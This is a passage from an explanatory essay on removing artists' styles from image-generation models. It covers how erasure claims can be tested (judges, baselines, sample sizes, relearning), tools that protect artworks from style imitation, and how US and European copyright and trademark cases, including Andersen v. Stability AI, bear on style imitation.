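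They propose that a developer should instead guarantee two rates:

$$P_r(a=1)\ge 1-\alpha,\qquad P_f(a=0)\ge\beta$$

For styles, $a$ could be 1 when the picture has the requested artist's style and 0 when it doesn't. $P_r$ covers requests for the styles that the developer wants to keep, and $P_f$ covers requests for the erased one. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.99$, requests for other artists would succeed at least 90 per cent of the time and requests for McKernan at most 1 per cent. Out of 10,000 requests for McKernan's style, up to 100 could still produce imitations. The developer could use any combination of edits and filters to meet these limits.

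The guarantee depends on how accurately a program or person decides whether $a$ is 1 or 0, and for many painters no reliable style score exists. It also assumes that real requests resemble those in the test, which stops being true once users look for ways around a block. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge this and think that statistical methods for changing conditions can handle it. Another objection is that data-protection rights concern how a company uses personal data, whatever the model produces. They reply that researchers should pursue that problem separately, which is reasonable but leaves part of McKernan's complaint unanswered.

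A company that hosts a model controls only what it checks. Chakrabarty and colleagues produced convincing imitations of novelists by fine-tuning ChatGPT, a hosted service. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models would have to screen the training examples as well as the prompts.

The developer of an open model has none of these controls after release. Whoever runs the model can skip the filters or add an adapter, and can also undo an erasure without meaning to. Bogen and colleagues note that any safeguards around such a model have to come from the people who build services with it. They suggest that judges and regulators should ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts rather than expect perfect results. For an open model, a reasonable effort might be an edit that stops people from casually imitating an artist by name, as long as the developer doesn't describe it as permanent.

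### Changing the pictures before anyone trains on them

Artists can also try to prevent imitation themselves by running a program on a painting before posting it. The program makes tiny changes to the pixels, meant to keep a model trained on the picture from learning its style. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected* explains that this is worth attempting for each picture separately because a model can need only one artwork to imitate its style. It also finds that the same protection works much better on some artworks than on others.

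The paper's own tool, PATINA, dates from November 2026. It applies a short trial protection to a picture, predicts how well six existing methods would work at nine strengths each, and recommends the weakest setting that should be enough. In a test on 300 artworks, the target was for about half of the imitations to lose the style or become unusable. When every artwork got the same setting, 17.8 per cent fell short of this target, compared with 3.8 per cent when PATINA chose the settings at the same average visibility of the changes. Among the hardest quarter, the figure fell from 48.4 to 3.0 per cent.

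The percentages may overstate the protection, because a picture can meet the target even if about half of the imitations still work. Someone who wants to imitate the artist can also clean the picture first. Against one strong form of cleaning, the best single method at full strength protected only 54 per cent of the artworks. For 48 per cent of the artworks, PATINA warned that no setting was likely to work against this cleaning, so the artist would at least know before posting.

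In 2023, Abrahamsen and Yao expected such protection to be brittle, because it relies on differences between how people and current models process a picture, and future models may process pictures differently. The tests of PATINA used versions of Stable Diffusion, and nobody yet knows whether its predictions hold for protection methods designed for newer transformer models such as FLUX. The changes also protect only the copies that carry them. McKernan could use PATINA on their next painting, but unprotected copies of their earlier paintings are already online.

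## What test would show that a model cannot imitate a style?

A developer who tells McKernan that a model can no longer imitate their style could be making any of three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- The name claim: prompts with McKernan's name in them no longer produce the style.
- The request claim: no ordinary request produces it, with or without the name.
- The relearning claim: nobody can cheaply teach the style back to the model.

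To support the claim that an artist's name no longer triggers the artist's style, a developer needs pictures from many prompts that combine the name with different subjects, and pictures from the same prompts without the name as a baseline. Judges who can recognise the style then look for it in both sets. If they see McKernan's style in 2 per cent of the pictures in each set, the name no longer has an effect.

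The request claim also covers descriptions of the brushwork and colours, titles of paintings, misspelt names and, if the model accepts pictures, uploaded paintings. "Ordinary" excludes nonsense strings found by running a search program against the model. Nobody can try every ordinary request, so a developer can only estimate how often such requests succeed, and the estimate holds only for the kinds of request tested. Even a model trained without McKernan's work could produce something similar from a detailed description, so for a fair comparison the baseline has to change to such a model.

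A relearning test checks whether the erasure is permanent. A developer trains the same kind of adapter on the edited model and on a model that never saw the artist, using the same paintings, and checks the pictures from both at regular intervals. Suppose the model that never saw the artist needs 1,000 training steps before judges find the style in half of its pictures. An edited model that needs 900 steps kept little of the style after the erasure, while one that needs only 100 kept most of it.

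### How researchers test erasure in 2026

Recent papers mostly test the name claim, usually with Van Gogh as the target. *Forget Many, Forget Right* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ScaPre, which calculates new weights with a formula, as UCE does, and can erase 50 concepts in two minutes. *OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) adapts ESD's idea to autoregressive image generators. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) erases styles from FLUX, and *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) steers Stable Diffusion 1.4 away from a style as it generates a picture. The table compares their style tests with those of two methods from earlier sections.

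| Method and source | Artists | Prompts or pictures | Judge | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActErase, Sun and colleagues | 3 | 50 prompts per artist | Style classifier | Name |
| *FlowErase-OPD* | 1 | 50 prompts | The same classifier | Name, but with no baseline |
| ScaPre, Deng and colleagues | 50 | Not stated | CLIP | Name, weakly |
| Obliviate, Shakibania and colleagues | 1 | 500 prompts | CLIP | Name, weakly |
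| CAPE, Zhang and colleagues | 7 | 3 prompts per artist, 5 pictures each | Several automatic scores | Name, with a few examples for requests |
| *Concept Removal Guidance* | 1 | 100 pictures per method | 30 people | Name |

The result of a classifier test depends on how many of the classifier's top guesses count. In the ActErase test, the classifier ranked Picasso first for 20 per cent of the unedited model's pictures, but in its top three for 98 per cent. After the erasure, it ranked him first for none of the edited model's pictures, but in its top five for 30 per cent.

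CLIP scores are harder to interpret. ScaPre lowered the average CLIP score for the 50 artists from 31.25 to 26.51. Obliviate lowered the score for Van Gogh from 24.52 to 20.54 on a model called Liquid. ScaPre's score after erasure is therefore higher than Obliviate's score before it. The papers use different prompts and models, so the numbers aren't comparable, and neither paper's scores measure what share of the pictures still has the style. *EGLOCE* (2026) warns that CLIP largely misses brushwork and other local texture, so an edit could lower the score without making any difference a person would notice.

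Some scores measure only how much a picture has changed. Zhang and colleagues measure the distance between each picture's CSD embeddings before and after the edit, and they acknowledge that redrawing the whole picture would also increase this distance. A model that produced only noise might therefore score very well.

*Concept Removal Guidance* is the only paper in the table with human judges, who matched each picture to Picasso, Van Gogh, Rembrandt, Warhol or Caravaggio. They picked Van Gogh for 83.7 per cent of the pictures meant to be in his style before the erasure, and for 25.9 per cent afterwards. Guessing would give 20 per cent. If the judges recognised some of the pictures made after the erasure and guessed evenly on the rest, they recognised about 7 per cent, since 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.2 ≈ 0.26.

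But people probably don't guess evenly. Someone who has to assign an ordinary painting of a wheat field to one of these five will probably choose Van Gogh, even if the brushwork is nothing like his. A "none of these" option would help. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) gives its automatic judge more choices, including "post-impressionist art", "cypress trees" and "unspecified artist style". This creates the opposite risk, because the judge might label a convincing Van Gogh imitation "cypress trees" if it shows cypresses, and the style would then be counted as erased.

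Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing the request claim. They compared CAPE with a filter that deletes artists' names from prompts. They requested Van Gogh's style in three ways: by naming him, by describing his brushstrokes and colours, and by disguising his name with odd spellings or other languages. In their examples, the filter failed on the descriptions and the disguised names, while CAPE suppressed the style in all three. A few examples of one very famous style can't show how often CAPE would fail.

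### Choosing the artists and the controls

A sound test starts with artists whose real works the judge can tell apart. If the judge is CSD, the developer can check this beforehand by calculating each artist's discrimination gap. For artists who fail this check, such as Levitan, Frochte suggests having people compare the model's pictures with real works. He also recommends a separate set of reference works for each technique an artist used, with a mix of subjects in each set.

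Someone also has to check who made the reference works. Raphael had a slightly negative gap in Frochte's collection because CSD placed works by Mantegna, the nearest other artist, closer to Raphael's than Raphael's were to one another. But Raphael's set included four copies after him and one work by his school. Without these five, CSD no longer placed Mantegna's works closer.

The developer must then confirm that the unedited model can produce the style and that the judge can recognise it. *FlowErase-OPD* reports that the classifier found no Van Gogh style in the edited model's pictures, but gives no figure for the unedited model, FLUX.1 Schnell. That figure could be low too. When Frochte prompted a related model, FLUX.1-dev, with the names of 15 artists, Van Gogh's works were the closest match for less than 3 per cent of the pictures prompted with his name, compared with 48 per cent for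 Georges de La Tour. Frochte notes that a low figure could mean either that the generator barely responds to the name or that CSD fails to recognise the result. A developer who used CSD to test FLUX.1-dev could therefore report that Van Gogh's style had been almost completely erased without having edited the model.

The test also needs artists from the same tradition whose styles are closest to the target's. *SHIFT* (2026) describes Picasso, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio as similar to Van Gogh, but hardly anybody would confuse them with him. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) does somewhat better by including Monet. Gauguin and Cuno Amiet would make the test harder still. In their test for McKernan, Pham and colleagues checked 24 other artists with 960 prompts. That is a good number of artists, but a developer would need to confirm that some of them paint like McKernan.

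Judges should see pictures in a neighbouring style, such as Gauguin's, mixed in with the rest. If they mistake those for Van Gogh's, they are recognising something that the two painters share. The edited model should also still be able to imitate Gauguin. Without this requirement, a model that had lost Post-Impressionism altogether would pass.

Finally, the test needs pictures made from the same prompts by a model trained without the artist's work. These show how often judges see the style when the artist's work can't have caused it. The rate may be high for a common technique, as it was when Frochte left Hals's name out of the prompts.

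### Who should judge?

Judges should not know which model made a picture. They could see five real works by the artist and one new picture, as in Gandikota and colleagues' study, and say whether the new picture is in the same style. The new pictures would come from the edited model, the unedited model and the model that never saw the artist, mixed in random order with some real works by the artist and the neighbours. Several people should judge each picture, because people often disagree about style.

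The choice of judges depends on what the developer wants to know.

| Judges | What they can establish |
|---|---|
| The public | Whether ordinary viewers would take the picture for the artist's |
| Experts | Whether it has what distinguishes the artist from similar artists |
| The artist | Whether it has what the artist cares about in the work |
| Buyers | Whether it could replace a commission |

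These groups could easily disagree, as trained and general readers did about the prompted imitations in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study. An art director might accept a picture that an expert would never attribute to McKernan, and McKernan would still lose the commission.

Artists may be biased in either direction when they judge whether a model can imitate them. They may be harsher on copies of their own work than other people are, as Porquet and colleagues' illustrators tended to be, so a developer who asked only the artist might conclude too easily that the style was gone. But an artist who is suing the developer has a reason to see the style in any picture the model makes. Artists also know which pictures they made, so the real works can't be a blind control for them. Their answers are still the best evidence of whether a model has captured what they value. For McKernan's complaint,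 which is about both the look and lost income, the public and buyers seem the most relevant judges.

Many developers will want to use a language model that accepts images as the judge. *SHIFT* uses GPT-4o, *EGLOCE* uses ChatGPT 5.1, and Shi and colleagues use GPT-5. In *Concept Removal Guidance*, GPT-4o's results agreed with the human results on which method was most selective. That is encouraging, but the five painters tested are famous. The style of an illustrator with a small following is harder to judge, because the judging model may have been trained on little of their work.

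Automatic judges can also give conflicting results on something much simpler than style. Shakibania and colleagues tried to remove the Coca-Cola logo from the image generator Emu3-Gen. After ordinary fine-tuning, a majority vote of three open models detected the logo in 64 per cent of the pictures, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash detected it in 20 per cent. A developer should therefore check an automatic judge's results against human judgements of the particular artist's style before relying on it.

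### How many clean pictures are enough?

Suppose the judges look at $n$ independent pictures from the edited model and find no imitation. If the true rate of imitations is $p$, the chance of this clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After a thousand clean pictures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 30,000 imitations in ten million requests. After fifty, it could be as high as about 6 per cent, or 600,000 imitations. To lower the limit to one in a million, the judges would need three million clean pictures.

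Small tests also rank methods poorly. *FlowErase-OPD* reports a rate of 0 for its own method and 0.04 for ESD. With one picture for each of the 50 prompts, the difference is two pictures.

The pictures must also be independent, but pictures from one prompt tend to resemble one another. If a developer makes 50 pictures from each of 20 prompts, and each prompt either always works or never does, the thousand pictures contain only 20 independent results. The limit is then about 14 per cent. Using a thousand different prompts is better. Pham and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures for McKernan, so tests of the right size are practical, at least when nobody has to look at every picture.

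The upper limit on the rate of imitation is higher if judges miss some imitations. If they notice only 80 per cent of them and find none in a thousand pictures, the limit is 0.375 per cent instead of 0.3. A developer can estimate the miss rate by testing judges on imitations from the unedited model, although a faint trace of the style in an edited model's pictures is probably harder to notice.

False alarms are a bigger problem, because the result is then never clean. Suppose judges see McKernan's style in 4 per cent of 1,000 pictures from the edited model, and in 4 per cent of 1,000 from a model that never saw McKernan's work. The difference is zero, but its 95 per cent margin of error is

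$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.04\times0.96}{1000}}\approx0.017$$

The edited model could therefore still imitate the style 1.7 percentage points more often than the other model, or 170,000 extra times in ten million requests. Reducing the margin to 0.3 points would take about 33,000 pictures from each model. That is far too many for a panel of experts to judge, so the developer has to decide in advance what difference is small enough to accept.

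### Which model should the edited one match?

Using "a model that never saw the artist" as the reference model requires deciding what to leave out of its training data. The narrowest choice is to leave out only the artist's own works. For Van Gogh, the training data would still include Amiet's copies, later imitations, and photographs of posters and exhibition walls. The reference model might then produce a fair imitation of Van Gogh, and an edited model that did the same would pass the test.

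Also leaving out the imitators, pupils and photographs makes the test stricter, but someone has to decide who counts as an imitator. For Rembrandt, that means judging which of his students painted too much like him. Removing all the students would also remove much of what the model could learn about Dutch painting of the period. The strictest test would compare the edited model with one trained on almost no art, like the one in *Opt-In Art*. That would be unfair, because the edited model would have to be worse at painting than a model that had missed only one painter.

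The choice of comparison model can decide the result. Suppose judges see McKernan's style in 4 per cent of pictures from a model trained without McKernan's works, 1 per cent from a model also trained without the imitators' works, and 0.1 per cent from a model trained without art. An edited model that scores 2 per cent would pass against the first and fail against the other two. The first comparison seems right if the artist objects to the use of their own paintings, since that complaint doesn't involve anyone else's pictures. If the artist objects to the look, it hardly matters where the model learned it, and the rate itself is more important than the comparison.

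The choice of comparison model also affects the relearning claim. A model trained on many other watercolours will learn McKernan's style faster than one trained only on photographs, even if neither was trained on a McKernan. So if the edited model learned the style faster than the model trained only on photographs, this would not prove that any of McKernan's style had survived.

Training any of these reference models from scratch is expensive, but researchers can avoid the cost by adding a style themselves. They could ask a painter for new work that has never been online, train an existing model further on it, erase the style, and compare the result with the model as it was before the added training. UnlearnCanvas already adds its styles by further training, so it could supply this comparison for its invented styles. But a style that a model learned last, from a small and tidy set of pictures,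 may be easier to erase than one it learned from thousands of scattered images in its original training.

### Which claims can developers test today?

Developers can test the name claim now for artists whose style the unedited model can produce and the judges can recognise. They need a few thousand varied prompts that include the artist's name, the same prompts without it, and a check that the automatic judge agrees with people. For an artist like Levitan, people would have to do all the judging, and it is unclear whether they could tell his style from Shishkin's reliably enough.

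The request claim can be tested only as a rate for a stated set of requests. A company that hosts its model is best placed to measure that rate, because it can sample what users type and repeat the test as their wording changes. The developer of an open model has to guess what people will ask. In both cases, the test can support a claim like "fewer than 3 in 1,000 requests of these kinds produce an imitation of McKernan", but not "the model cannot imitate McKernan".

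None of the papers in the table tests the relearning claim for a style. Training the adapters would take little compute, but training the reference model for a real artist would take a lot, so for now researchers could run the full test only on styles they had added themselves. For a style in the original training data, they could compare how quickly the edited model relearns it with how quickly the same model learns the style of a similar painter whose work was not in that data. This evidence would be rough, since some styles are easier to learn than others, but if the model learned the erased styles much faster across many pairs of painters, that would strongly suggest they were still partly in the model.

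## Does copyright law call for styles to be removed?

US copyright law protects artists' works but not their styles, so a developer has no general duty to remove McKernan's style from a model. McKernan could still have a claim if a developer copied McKernan's paintings without permission to train a model, or if the model produced a picture too similar to one of them. Courts are now considering, in several lawsuits, how far imitating a style can support such claims.

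### Ideas and expression

Copyright protects how a work expresses its ideas, but not the ideas themselves. Anyone may paint a dreamlike woman in green and purple watercolour, but copying McKernan's painting of one requires permission or a defence such as fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying.

Courts usually treat style as an idea, which copyright does not protect. If it did, the first painter to work in a new style could stop everyone else from using it. In 2020, for example, a federal court in Michigan rejected a claim to own the copyright in "the anime art style".

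*Elements of Style* (Sobel, 2024) argues that the slogan "you can't copyright style" is misleading. "Style" can mean a genre, the manner of one artist, or the look of a single work, and the last of these can include protected expression. Judges also tend to call something "style" after they have decided not to protect it, which makes the slogan true by definition. Changing a style can change what a work expresses. For example, "Amazing Grace" would express something different at a funeral if the band played it as a fast polka. Sobel describes how courts decide cases and does not recommend that they protect more.

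### How courts judge similarity

An artist who sues over a picture must show that the defendant copied the artist's work and took too much of its protected expression. Substantial similarity is the test for the second point. Sobel describes the two most influential versions:

- In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), a New York appeals court allowed experts to help decide whether any copying had happened. Whether the copying went too far then depended on the reactions of a lay audience.
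- In *Sid & Marty Krofft v. McDonald's* (1977), a California appeals court first compared the works on specific criteria that experts could list and analyse. The second step asked how an ordinary reasonable person would respond, without any analysis.

Suppose McKernan had painted a woman with green hair, seen from behind, with three moths on her left shoulder. Under the *Krofft* test, an expert might list the watercolour, the green hair, the pose and the placing of the moths. Copyright doesn't protect watercolour or green hair on their own, but it could protect the whole arrangement. A generated picture with the same pose and moths would risk infringing. One that shared only the watercolour and the greens probably would not infringe, even if it reminded everybody of McKernan.

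Judges find it harder to separate idea from expression in pictures than in novels, which they can break down into plot, characters and dialogue. In a 2005 case about a photograph, Judge Lewis Kaplan wrote that for such works "the line itself is meaningless", not just unclear. Sobel thinks style is the hardest case. It is an overall effect, so a lawyer who takes it apart may be left with only techniques that anyone can use.

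Bogen and colleagues point out that no measure of similarity can determine which pictures a court would find substantially similar. Copying a colour scheme, for example, may be a problem with one work but not with another. A CSD score, whether low or high, would therefore not establish whether a developer had infringed copyright.

### Where style becomes expression

The leading case on style in pictures concerns a *New Yorker* cover by Saul Steinberg, which shows Manhattan large in the foreground and the rest of the world as a few shapes beyond the Hudson. Columbia Pictures used a similar design for a film poster. In 1987 a New York court ruled for Steinberg, noting the "striking stylistic relationship" between the cover and the poster and calling style "one ingredient of 'expression'". Sobel cites the case as evidence that courts can protect an original combination of elements even if nobody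 could own the separate elements.

The case is less helpful to an artist whose style is used in a completely new scene. The poster also copied Steinberg's bird's-eye view across the edge of Manhattan, and some of its buildings and cars could have been mistaken for his. A model that drew a Parisian café in his sketchy, whimsical style would have copied much less.

Courts may also protect some styles more than others. In 1978 a federal appeals court considered the case of a wildlife painter who had sold the copyright in his painting of a cardinal and later painted a similar one. The court found no infringement, reasoning that realistic pictures of the same bird are bound to look alike, and suggested that a painter like Monet would have a stronger copyright. Sobel objects that the cardinals were stylised too, since real birds are not flat, motionless and set against plain white. On the court's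 reasoning, though, McKernan's invented colours would strengthen a copyright more than an accurately painted wing would.

Most artists who object to imitation are thinking of a style that runs through many of their works, and the law is much less favourable to claims over such a style. The artist Maya Hayuk sued Starbucks over advertisements with bright, overlapping geometric shapes like those in several of her paintings. A New York court dismissed the case in 2016 because she had to show that the advertisements were substantially similar to a particular work, and she had not done so.

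Fictional characters are an exception. In 1995 a California court stopped Honda from showing a car commercial with a suave hero in a tuxedo, because the hero resembled James Bond as he had developed over sixteen films. In a later case about the Batmobile, an appeals court ruled that to be protected, a character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable whenever it appears, and be especially distinctive.

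Sobel uses these cases to show that courts can find protected expression spread across several works. If they can do this for Bond, they could in principle do it for McKernan. The analogy is limited, though, because Bond can be described as a person with a set of traits, while McKernan's style might appear in a picture of anything. Critics of the character cases also worry that the owner of Bond could end up controlling every film about a stylish spy. This worry is stronger for a style, because a style covers more possible works.

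Claims about text have recently got past the first stage of litigation. Naraghi's *Courts Decline to Short-Circuit AI Copyright Claims* reports that, in a case against the AI company Cohere, it was enough for news publishers to allege that the system's output closely tracked their phrasing, structure and stylistic choices. Cullen and Dykman's *AI Lawsuits Are Coming* describes a similar ruling against OpenAI, over ChatGPT outputs that used the characters, plot, themes and tone of George R. R. Martin's novels. Style was one of several similarities in both cases, so neither ruling protects Martin's style when someone uses it in a new story.

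Some lawyers would like the law to change. *When Style Becomes Substance* (2026) proposes treating style like architecture, where US copyright already covers a building's overall form and arrangement of spaces. It also suggests relying on the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial uses of their identity. Lemley (2024), in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, argues that generative AI puts considerable strain on the idea–expression distinction and the substantial similarity test, as more of the creativity goes into asking the right questions.

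### Andersen v. Stability AI

The lawsuit that McKernan and two other artists began in January 2023 now has ten named artists, including Greg Rutkowski, and a fourth defendant, Runway AI. Fenwick's *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward* notes that the artists conceded in their first complaint that no output was likely to be "a close match for any specific image in training data". This concession fairly describes imitating a style, but it seriously weakens a copyright claim about outputs. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed everything except the claim that Stability AI had copied pictures to train its model.

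The artists then rewrote their complaint and did much better. In August 2024, Orrick let them argue that the trained model itself contains copies of their works, and that Stability AI and Runway induced other people to infringe (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss*, 2024). At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the artists still have to prove them.

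The artists argue that the model contains copies of images, partly because Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. This cannot be literally true, because two gigabytes shared among 2.3 billion images is less than one byte per image. The file could still contain near-copies of a small number of images, and the artists also cite research in which models reproduced some of their training data.

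The artists came closest to suing over style itself in their claim for unjust enrichment, which means profiting unfairly at someone else's expense. They told the court that the claim was mainly about the ability of Stability AI's product to "mimic Plaintiffs' artistic style" and benefit from their reputations. Orrick replied that they had not alleged this in their complaint, which was about the use of their works, a matter for copyright law. He dismissed the claim but gave them one more chance to rewrite it.

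No such claim remained by October 2026. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the case continues with copyright claims against all four defendants and trademark-law claims against Midjourney. On 29 September 2027, Orrick will hear arguments on whether the artists can represent a wider class and whether he can decide any claims without a trial. He has set no trial date.

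McKernan's position is weaker than that of some of the other artists. The complaint that Orrick considered in 2024 lists six artists who had registered the relevant copyrights before the suit began, and McKernan is not one of them. McKernan is also not one of the five artists who brought the trademark-law claims against Midjourney.

### Artists' names and trade dress

Five of the artists bring two claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute. Midjourney's chief executive had posted a list of more than 4,700 artists' names, including these five, and promoted it as showing the styles the product could imitate. The five also say that Midjourney displayed pictures made with their names in its public "showcase".

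Their first claim, false endorsement, is that consumers would probably think the artists had approved the product. Midjourney replied that the names came from Wikipedia and the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Orrick postponed the question of whether consumers would be confused. The claim concerns how the company used the names, so it does not depend on how good the imitations are.

The second claim concerns trade dress, the distinctive look that buyers use to identify a product's source. A trade dress claim has to describe the look concretely, so the artists' lawyers had to list characteristic features, as Goodman's theory of style requires. Sarah Andersen's work is "simple, cartoony, and often strictly in black and white", and her best-known comic features a young woman with dark hair, big eyes and a striped shirt. Rutkowski is known for "lavish fantasy scenes rendered in a classical painting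 style".

The first description would help someone pick out Andersen's comics, but the second would fit many fantasy illustrators, so a developer who erased everything it covers would remove far more than Rutkowski's style. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found some of the descriptions vague and possibly too broad, but enough for now when combined with the example pictures and the other allegations.

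The artists also call CLIP a "trade dress database" that can recall each artist's look. That description overstates how separate the styles are in CLIP, which has no entry for Rutkowski that someone could delete.

Courts have disagreed about whether trade dress can cover a painter's style. Sobel cites a 1992 decision that temporarily stopped a company from selling art in the style of a series called *Women in Cafés*, and a 1998 decision that suggests trade dress can't cover a style. If Andersen and the others succeed, trademark law could protect a recognisable look that copyright does not. But it would mainly help artists whose look buyers already associate with them.

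### Two disputes about how pictures look

Robert Santora, a freelance artist who had created covers for Sandra Brown's novels, accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to make new covers derived from his (Weld, 2025, *Artist Accuses Hachette Of AI-Created Copyright Violations*). A New York judge dismissed his claims in July 2026. Santora had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the new covers, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

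Romance covers tend to look alike whoever makes them. Farella Braun + Martel's *Romancing the AI* lists dramatic lighting, striking couples, flowing fabrics and bold lettering as standard features. These shared features make it hard to tell copying from following the genre. Alleging that the publisher used AI did not remove the need to show similarity to particular pictures.

EVOX Productions, which licenses photographs of cars, made a broader claim in July 2026, when it sued Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and the model-sharing company Hugging Face over about 104,000 photographs that it says were in Stable Diffusion's training data. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) describes the defence filed that October. Stability AI argues, among other things, that training was fair use, that users rather than the company generate the pictures,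 and that EVOX is trying to protect a photographic "look" made up of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting.

The court has not yet ruled and has scheduled a hearing for 11 January 2027. A win for Stability AI on the "look" would not necessarily hurt painters. Car photographs for dealers are more like the cardinals than like a Monet, because they are meant to show the car accurately. A judge could refuse to protect white backgrounds and still find that someone had copied too much of a surreal painting.

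### Can an imitation harm a market without copying a work?

Market dilution is the theory that AI output can hurt artists' sales by flooding the market with competing work, even if no single output copies anything. A developer who copied McKernan's paintings for training will probably argue that the copying was fair use, and one factor a court must consider is the effect on the market for the originals. So although copyright does not protect style itself, imitations of that style could help show that copying the paintings was unlawful.

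The US Copyright Office supported this theory in May 2025, in a pre-publication version of its report on AI training. The Office acknowledged that the issue was new, but thought that imitating a creator's style could harm the creator's market even when no output was substantially similar to a particular work.

The next month, Judge Vince Chhabria considered the theory in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which 13 authors sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that he found Meta's use highly transformative, meaning that it served a very different purpose from the books, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm. They lost because, in the words of The American Bazaar, they "hadn't presented enough evidence" that Meta's AI would dilute the market for their work.

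Chhabria was careful to limit his ruling. Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit* quotes him as saying that the authors "made the wrong arguments" and had not gathered the evidence a better argument would have needed. That same week, another San Francisco judge, William Alsup, had rejected the theory in a case against Anthropic. He compared the authors' complaint in that case to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well could lead to competing works.

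A school, unlike a model, cannot cheaply mass-produce text in a chosen novelist's style, which weakens Alsup's comparison. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that readers preferred imitations by fine-tuned models to those by trained writers, which is the kind of evidence the *Kadrey* plaintiffs lacked. But the finding does not show lost sales, and it concerns models trained further on one author's books. Llama as Meta released it might imitate the same author much less well.

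In September 2026, Law360's *IP Notebook* still called the theory unsettled. Judge Sidney Stein may soon have to consider it, because OpenAI has asked him to rule on fair use without a trial in cases brought by authors and news publishers. In a brief opposing OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues that AI companies already pay for licences to train on other people's work. If they do, a creator could lose a licence fee even if the model never imitated anyone.

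Market dilution would give developers a reason to suppress styles, but removing the styles of individual artists might not be enough. A romance novelist could lose sales to thousands of generated romances that sound nothing like her. Those books would compete with hers because they share a genre, and a developer could hardly remove all romance from a language model.

### Two European rulings

Courts in Europe have so far focused on whether a model contains copies of works. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs, because its weights do not store them. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised.

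Neither ruling made style protectable, but the difference between them could affect the choice between using a filter and editing the model's weights. If memorised works inside a model count as copies, a filter would hide them from users without removing them. Editing the weights could help, but only if it destroyed the memorised material. An edit that only redirected an artist's name would also leave the copies in the model.

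### What companies do without being told to

OpenAI's rule against imitating living artists is company policy, and it blocks more than US copyright law does, because many of the pictures it prevents would not copy any particular work. But the rule does not cover an illustrator who died in 1990, even though that illustrator still has protected works, since US copyright usually lasts for 70 years after an artist's death.

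Restricting artists' names is convenient because a program can detect a name far more reliably than a style. But the image model could still receive the style without the name. The earlier instructions for DALL·E 3 replaced a recent artist's name with a description of the artist's style. Midjourney once treated artists' names very differently, as its list of 4,700 names shows.

A hosted service's policy doesn't apply to people who run their own models. In October 2022 a Reddit user trained Stable Diffusion on 32 pictures by Hollie Mengert, an American illustrator, and posted the resulting model for anyone to download. Sobel shows that the model's pictures differ from Mengert's in composition but share their overall look. He thinks an even-handed court might find infringement in such a case, though the decisions about bodies of work suggest that Mengert would struggle to prove it.

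### What erasure could do in a legal dispute

Erasure is most useful for reducing near-copies. A request that names McKernan is more likely than most to produce a picture close to one of McKernan's paintings, so weakening the name's effect on the output should lower the risk. A developer concerned only with infringement could target the memorised pictures and leave the style alone.

Bogen and colleagues warn that preventing a model from drawing anything too close to Mickey Mouse might suppress other cartoon mice. It would also block parodies and other fair uses, because no unlearning method can tell them apart from infringement, which even courts struggle to do.

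Erasing styles could also help a developer show good faith. Before holding a company responsible for inducing its users to infringe, a court looks for signs that the company meant to encourage infringement, such as statements in its advertising. A developer that had erased artists' styles and published honest test results could cite both as evidence that it had no such intent. This evidence would be weaker if the developer also advertised the artists' names, or knew that users could bring the styles back with a simple description.

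A settlement could go further than any court, because the parties can agree to terms the law does not require. Anthropic's settlement with authors, which a judge approved in July 2026, was for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per title. NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026) reports that some consider this small compensation for the continuing threat from generative models. A promise to suppress imitations would address that threat more directly than money. To be enforceable, it would have to specify which artists and kinds of request it covers, who judges whether an output is an imitation, the highest acceptable rate of imitation, and whether it applies to future models.

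Erasure cannot undo the copying done during training. If a court finds that copying unlawful, the developer is still liable after editing the model, although the edit might influence the remedy the court orders. US law allows a court to order the destruction of infringing articles, and a developer might offer an edit as a less drastic alternative. Bogen and colleagues advise judges to weigh the practical limits of unlearning before accepting an edit instead.

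An edited model also cannot show that the original would have produced the same picture without the artist's work. This matters because someone who creates a similar work independently does not infringe. A company might retrain its model without McKernan's paintings, get a similar picture, and argue that the paintings had not caused the first one. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because the remaining data may include copies of the paintings or works derived from them. An artist might argue the reverse, that a different picture from the retrained model shows the paintings caused the first one, but two models trained on exactly the same data can also produce different pictures. An edited model is worse evidence than a retrained one, because McKernan's paintings had already shaped its weights before the edit.

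Erasing styles also wouldn't address the claim that Midjourney falsely implied the artists' endorsement. To address that claim, the company would need to stop using the artists' names to promote its product, which requires no change to the model.
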